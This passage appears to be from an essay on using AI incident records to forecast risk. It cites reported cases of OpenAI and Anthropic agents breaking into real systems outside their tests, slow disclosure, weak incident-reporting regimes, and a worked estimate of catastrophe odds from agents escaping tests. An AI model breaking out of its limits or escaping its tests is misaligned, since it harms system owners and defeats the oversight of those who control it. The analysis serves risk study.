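A single incident can prove that something is possible. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have now acted on real systems outside their tests, so forecasters can no longer assume that agents will stay within the limits their developers set. Forecasters can't tell from these cases how often this happens unless the developers also publish how many tests ended without trouble. Three break-ins in 100 tests would suggest a much stronger tendency than three in ten million.

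Incidents also show which safeguards fail and how quickly people respond. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins at the end of July, although the tests went back to April. Australia's prime minister announced a new AI safety regulator about five months after the breach of the health department website. These delays did little damage, but similar ones would matter a great deal if an agent were copying itself or a pathogen were spreading.

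In an August 2026 post on the AI Incident Database's blog, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton argue that incident data becomes more valuable when people use it to prevent similar incidents. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and near misses. AI has no equally developed system for this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the European Union's code of practice asked companies to analyse the root causes of incidents before the EU had described how. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

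One can also argue that the record should influence the ranking itself. Anyone can claim that their favorite risk has a heavy tail, and if ordinary experience can't count against that claim, it is hard to see what could. The harms in the databases have happened to real people, while many catastrophe scenarios rest on a chain of assumptions. This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates for risks with no track record, but a weaker reason to treat those risks as small, since the lack of data is equally compatible with a heavy tail.

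Engineers have a partial answer, which US nuclear regulators use to study events that could have led to a reactor accident. They take a real failure and estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Suppose AI agents escape from tests ten times a year, and a catastrophe would require three more safeguards to fail, each with a 1 in 20 chance. The yearly rate of catastrophe is then

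10 × (1/20)³ = 1 in 800

Incident reports could improve the estimates for the number of escapes and for any safeguard that people have seen tested. They would help much less with the last safeguard, which may never have faced a real threat. If the last two safeguards always failed together, as they could if they shared a flaw, the rate would be 1 in 40, which is twenty times higher. The record of small incidents stopped by the first safeguard would still look the same.
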